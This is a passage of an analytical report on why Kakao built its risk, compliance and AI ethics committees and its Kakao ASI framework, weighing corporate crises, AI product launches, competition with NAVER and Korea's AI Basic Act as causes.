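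The ERM Committee was most likely created in December 2022. That month, the board's ESG Committee heard a report on how Kakao was managing its non-financial risks and what it planned to do next. The ERM Committee's monthly meetings may have started in 2023, which would explain Choi's date. The board's 2023 agendas, in Kakao's *Public Notice*, include no item creating the committee. This is consistent with a 2022 start, although a committee under the chief executive may not have needed a board vote. The committee came after the fire whether it began in December or a few months later.

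Kakao also gives two accounts of why it created the ERM Committee. In the chapter on the outage, it says the failure reminded it of the importance of managing risk across the group, and then introduces the committee. It adds that the main affiliates will set up similar bodies, which will work with Kakao's committee on group-wide risks. In *A Message from the ESG Committee Chair*, Choi instead presents the committee as the next step after the regulation and the risk officer, and doesn't mention the outage.

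Both accounts may be true. Kakao describes the ERM Committee as the "risk management committee" required by its regulation. If the March 2022 version already included that requirement, Kakao had planned the committee before the fire, but it may have added the requirement later. The committee's broad remit also suggests that the outage was not the only reason for it. The inquiry found that Kakao had lacked an emergency team to coordinate its engineers, and a committee that also reviews taxes and climate change is an indirect way to fix that. The outage probably added urgency to a reform that had been moving slowly.

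### The compliance committee and the council

The case that Kakao introduced central oversight in response to the crises is strongest for the Compliance and Trust Committee. Kakao announced the committee on 3 November 2023, about two weeks after its investment chief was arrested, and admitted then that its management was in crisis. Asia Business Daily wrote that Kakao "hastily decided" to set up the committee as the authorities investigated its executives.

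The committee's powers and its chair's expertise also match the issues in the crises. It reviews large share trades and takeovers, which were central to the SM case. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Beom-su "Will Make Every Bone-Cutting Effort"* describes its chair, Kim So-young, as an expert in fair trade and capital markets. Fair trade was the issue in the taxi cases, and capital markets law in the SM case. If Kakao had mainly been worried about AI, it would probably have included an AI safety specialist among the seven members.

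Besides winning back the public's trust, Kakao may have wanted the committee to help its executives in court. Samsung created a similar committee after a court that was retrying its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, advised the company to set up an effective compliance system. Kakao's executives knew that they might soon face judges too, and a committee led by a former Supreme Court justice could help show that the company was reforming. There is no direct evidence that this was a motive, but it would explain why Kakao acted so quickly.

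Asia Business Daily traces the CA Council back to 2017, when Kakao opened a Community Growth Center to help its affiliates find profitable business models and attract investment. The center could coordinate opinions but had no real control. In 2022, after the Kakao Pay share sale and criticism in the National Assembly over harm to small businesses, Kakao replaced it with the Community Alignment Center. Kakao renamed the new center the CA Council in early 2023 and rebuilt it in January 2024, during the SM investigation.

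Kakao first centralised to help its companies grow, then strengthened central control after two rounds of scandal. When founder Kim Beom-su announced the rebuilt council, he said the group needed a management system that met "society's expectations and trust". The board had approved stricter internal controls on investments and acquisitions on 28 December 2023, five days before the announcement, and in February the council began reviewing affiliates' deals. These measures are consistent with a response to the investigation Kakao faced over an acquisition.

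There was also an older business reason for a stronger council. According to the newspaper, affiliates had often gone ahead with their own plans even when founder Kim Beom-su opposed them at top-level meetings. The Community Alignment Center also considered selling Kakao Mobility but dropped the idea, in part because the affiliate's employees objected. Kim therefore had good reason to want more control even without a criminal case. The SM investigation made that control urgent and probably made affiliates less willing to resist.

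### Was the ethics committee really older than the crises?

The best evidence against a crisis explanation is how early Kakao began working on AI ethics. Its algorithm ethics charter of January 2018 came before all eight crises. The Community Technology Ethics Committee began almost three months before the fire, so it wasn't a response to the outage either.

But the committee came after the Kakao Pay scandal. It was launched by the Community Alignment Center, which Kakao had created partly in response to that scandal. One of the committee's jobs was to make the group's algorithms more transparent. The Fair Trade Commission ruled on the taxi algorithm seven months later, so it was presumably already investigating when the committee started work.

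Kakao's stated reason was more general. Hong Eun-taek, then co-chief executive, said the committee would discuss how to meet the responsibilities of a leading technology company, as Kang reported. Kakao (2022) says it would inspect technology ethics across the group and look for ways to develop them together with society. Neither statement mentions a scandal. A connection is still possible, since companies rarely mention recent scandals when they announce an ethics committee.

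Kakao says it made the April 2024 change to the Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee in response to "higher social standards" and to fulfil its responsibilities as a technology company. The quoted phrase could refer to anger about Kakao's conduct, public worry about generative AI, or both.

The rebuilding of the council is the simplest explanation for the timing. The council formed an ESG committee in February 2024, and the ethics body moved under it two months later. The ethics body's new job of writing common policies matched the group's wider move away from autonomous management. The crises therefore probably contributed indirectly, by strengthening the council.

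The subcommittee's policies are only loosely connected to Kakao's own scandals. None of the policies it adopted in its first year would have prevented the outage or the SM purchases. The Core checklist's questions on bias and transparency might have exposed the problem with the taxi algorithm, but Kakao doesn't present the checklist as a lesson from that case.

### Why did Kakao ASI appear in October 2024?

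Kakao describes Kakao ASI as a way to minimise the risks of developing and running AI and to build safe and ethical systems. It doesn't present the framework as a lesson from the outage or the SM case. Several other events could explain the framework's timing.

The launch of Kanana is the most convincing explanation. Kakao unveiled its Kanana service on 22 October 2024, the day before it presented Kakao ASI at the same conference. The timing isn't strong evidence, because companies save many announcements for their annual conferences. Kakao's decision to put the AI Safety team inside Kanana X, its AI services unit, is stronger evidence. If the crises had been the main reason, Kakao would more naturally have placed the team with its compliance or risk management staff.

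The user autonomy principle also suggests that AI products prompted central oversight. Kakao adopted the principle in response to harm from overreliance on AI, not to any of its own eight crises. That harm mattered to a company about to offer a chatbot to millions of people.

Competition with NAVER probably influenced the form of Kakao's announcement and may have influenced its timing, but it is unlikely to be the reason Kakao began the work. NAVER published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, four months before Kakao ASI. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* calls NAVER's framework the first of its kind in South Korea. Kakao, an ambitious rival, would not have wanted to go without one for long. Both companies gave their frameworks similar names and promised to find, assess and manage risks throughout the life of an AI system. But Kakao had created its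 AI Safety team two months before NAVER's announcement, and it didn't copy NAVER's release rules or timetable for reassessments.

The AI Seoul Summit is a weaker explanation. It took place in May 2024, a month after Kakao created the team. Kakao could have been preparing for it, but the pledge it joined there did not require a safety framework. The summit explains NAVER's framework much better, because NAVER had promised to publish one.

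### Did the AI Basic Act force Kakao's hand?

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, two months after Kakao ASI appeared. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Kakao's staff could have followed the bills while designing the framework, so the dates don't rule out some influence.

The Act concentrates on two kinds of AI. A company that offers generative AI, such as a chatbot or an image generator, must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label the output. "High-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety, carries further duties to manage risks, protect users and provide human oversight. Kakao's chatbots clearly fall under the rules on generative AI. A model that KakaoBank used to decide on loans would probably count as high-impact, and the bank would have to meet those duties itself. The Act also sets safety requirements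 for models trained with enormous amounts of computing, but Kakao's small open models fall far below that threshold.

According to Chambers, Korean law doesn't generally require companies to have an AI committee or to appoint directors who specialise in AI. But directors have a general duty to supervise the company and could be liable if they fail to set up adequate controls for AI risks. Kakao therefore has a good legal reason to have some system for managing AI risk, but it can decide which committees to use.

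Kakao probably did not design Kakao ASI mainly to comply with the coming Act. A framework designed for that purpose would probably separate high-impact systems from the rest, but the published framework has no such category. Kakao may have left it out because it thought it was too early to use terms that lawmakers could still change.

The Act explains Kakao's later work better, such as its transparency guidelines and the compliance committee's discussion of AI governance five months after the law took effect. The planned risk-based checklist would also fit the Act's approach, although KakaoBank was using risk grades before the Act.

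### A committee built for other risks

Kakao's crises may have influenced its oversight of AI indirectly, by helping to create committees that the company later used for AI. If so, the crises would help explain why the committees existed and perhaps how quickly Kakao could set up AI oversight, but not why it needed that oversight.

The ERM Committee is the clearest example, because Kakao simply added the review of AI assessments to its existing work.

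AI was on the ERM Committee's list of risks well before Kakao ASI. Kakao published its ESG report for 2022 in May 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes ESG Report '2022 Kakao's Promise and Responsibility'*. The report's table of major risks starts with technology ethics, defined as the need to manage the harmful side effects of new technologies such as AI, cloud computing and blockchain. Kakao's main response at that stage was to cite its technology ethics committee. Kakao ASI later gave the ERM Committee much more specific material, including test results for particular models.

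Under Kakao's basic principles for risk management, staff were also already supposed to start managing risks before a project began and check them throughout technology development, service planning and operation, much as they do under Kakao ASI. This similarity makes it likely that the framework's designers adapted a process their colleagues already knew, but it doesn't prove it, since many companies manage risk this way.

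This history may also explain why the ERM process grades the scale of a risk by the damage to Kakao. That makes sense for a process meant to protect the company from outages, lawsuits and financial losses. A committee designed for AI from the start might have given the most weight to harm to users.

Using the ERM Committee also had advantages, because it already had a route to the board and regular contact with senior leaders. A new AI committee would have had to build these connections and might have struggled to get executives' attention.

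It is hard to say what Kakao would have done without the crises, but it would probably still have created an AI Safety team, because it was about to release chatbots that needed guardrails. Its risk regulation came before the fire, so it might also have set up an ERM Committee, though perhaps later. The Core checklist seems more doubtful, because the old ethics committee worked by consensus, and without a stronger council Kakao might have found it harder to make every member use a common form. The crises may therefore have influenced AI oversight across the group more than oversight inside Kakao.

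### Do the changes of 2026 fit these explanations?

Kakao's reorganisation of the CA Council in February 2026 is a rough test of the explanations, because each implies a different outcome once the worst of the crises had passed.

| If the main cause was | One would expect Kakao to | What Kakao did |
|---|---|---|
| The crises | Loosen central control as the pressure eased | Loosened it in most fields, but kept the compliance committee |
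| The need to coordinate a large group | Keep control of money and senior appointments | Kept offices for investment, finance and personnel |
| The launch of AI products | Keep or strengthen AI oversight whatever happened to the council | Kept the AI Safety team, updated Kakao ASI and added outside advisers |
| Committees inherited from earlier reforms | Disrupt AI oversight when it reorganised for other reasons | Dissolved the committee above the ethics subcommittee, which carried on |

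The first expectation was only partly correct. Kakao began winding down its emergency measures in March 2025, when it closed the management reform committee. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Kim Beom-su Resigns as CA Council Chairman* reports that this committee had always been temporary and that the remaining committees were to continue its work. Kakao abolished those committees too, less than a year later.

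The pressure had eased by then but not ended, because prosecutors were appealing Kim Beom-su's acquittal and a court had just upheld the open chat fine. Kakao said it wanted to make decisions faster, which could mean that it thought its emergency was ending or only that it found its committees slow.

The three offices Kakao kept show that it also wanted central control for ordinary business reasons. Any large group has to manage its money and senior staff, whether or not prosecutors are investigating it.

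The ethics subcommittee's history only weakly supports the idea of inherited committees. The subcommittee lost its place in the council because of a reorganisation that had little to do with AI, but by the summer it had a new chair and a panel of advisers. Belonging to the council may have helped it gain authority in 2024, but it could evidently work without the ESG committee above it.

All four expectations held at least partly, but it is easy to write expectations that fit a known outcome. The most useful evidence is that Kakao gave affiliates more freedom in most fields while increasing its oversight of AI. If the crises had been the main reason for both general control and AI oversight, Kakao would probably have relaxed both as the pressure eased. Either new products or the AI Basic Act, which took effect ten days before the reorganisation, can explain the difference.
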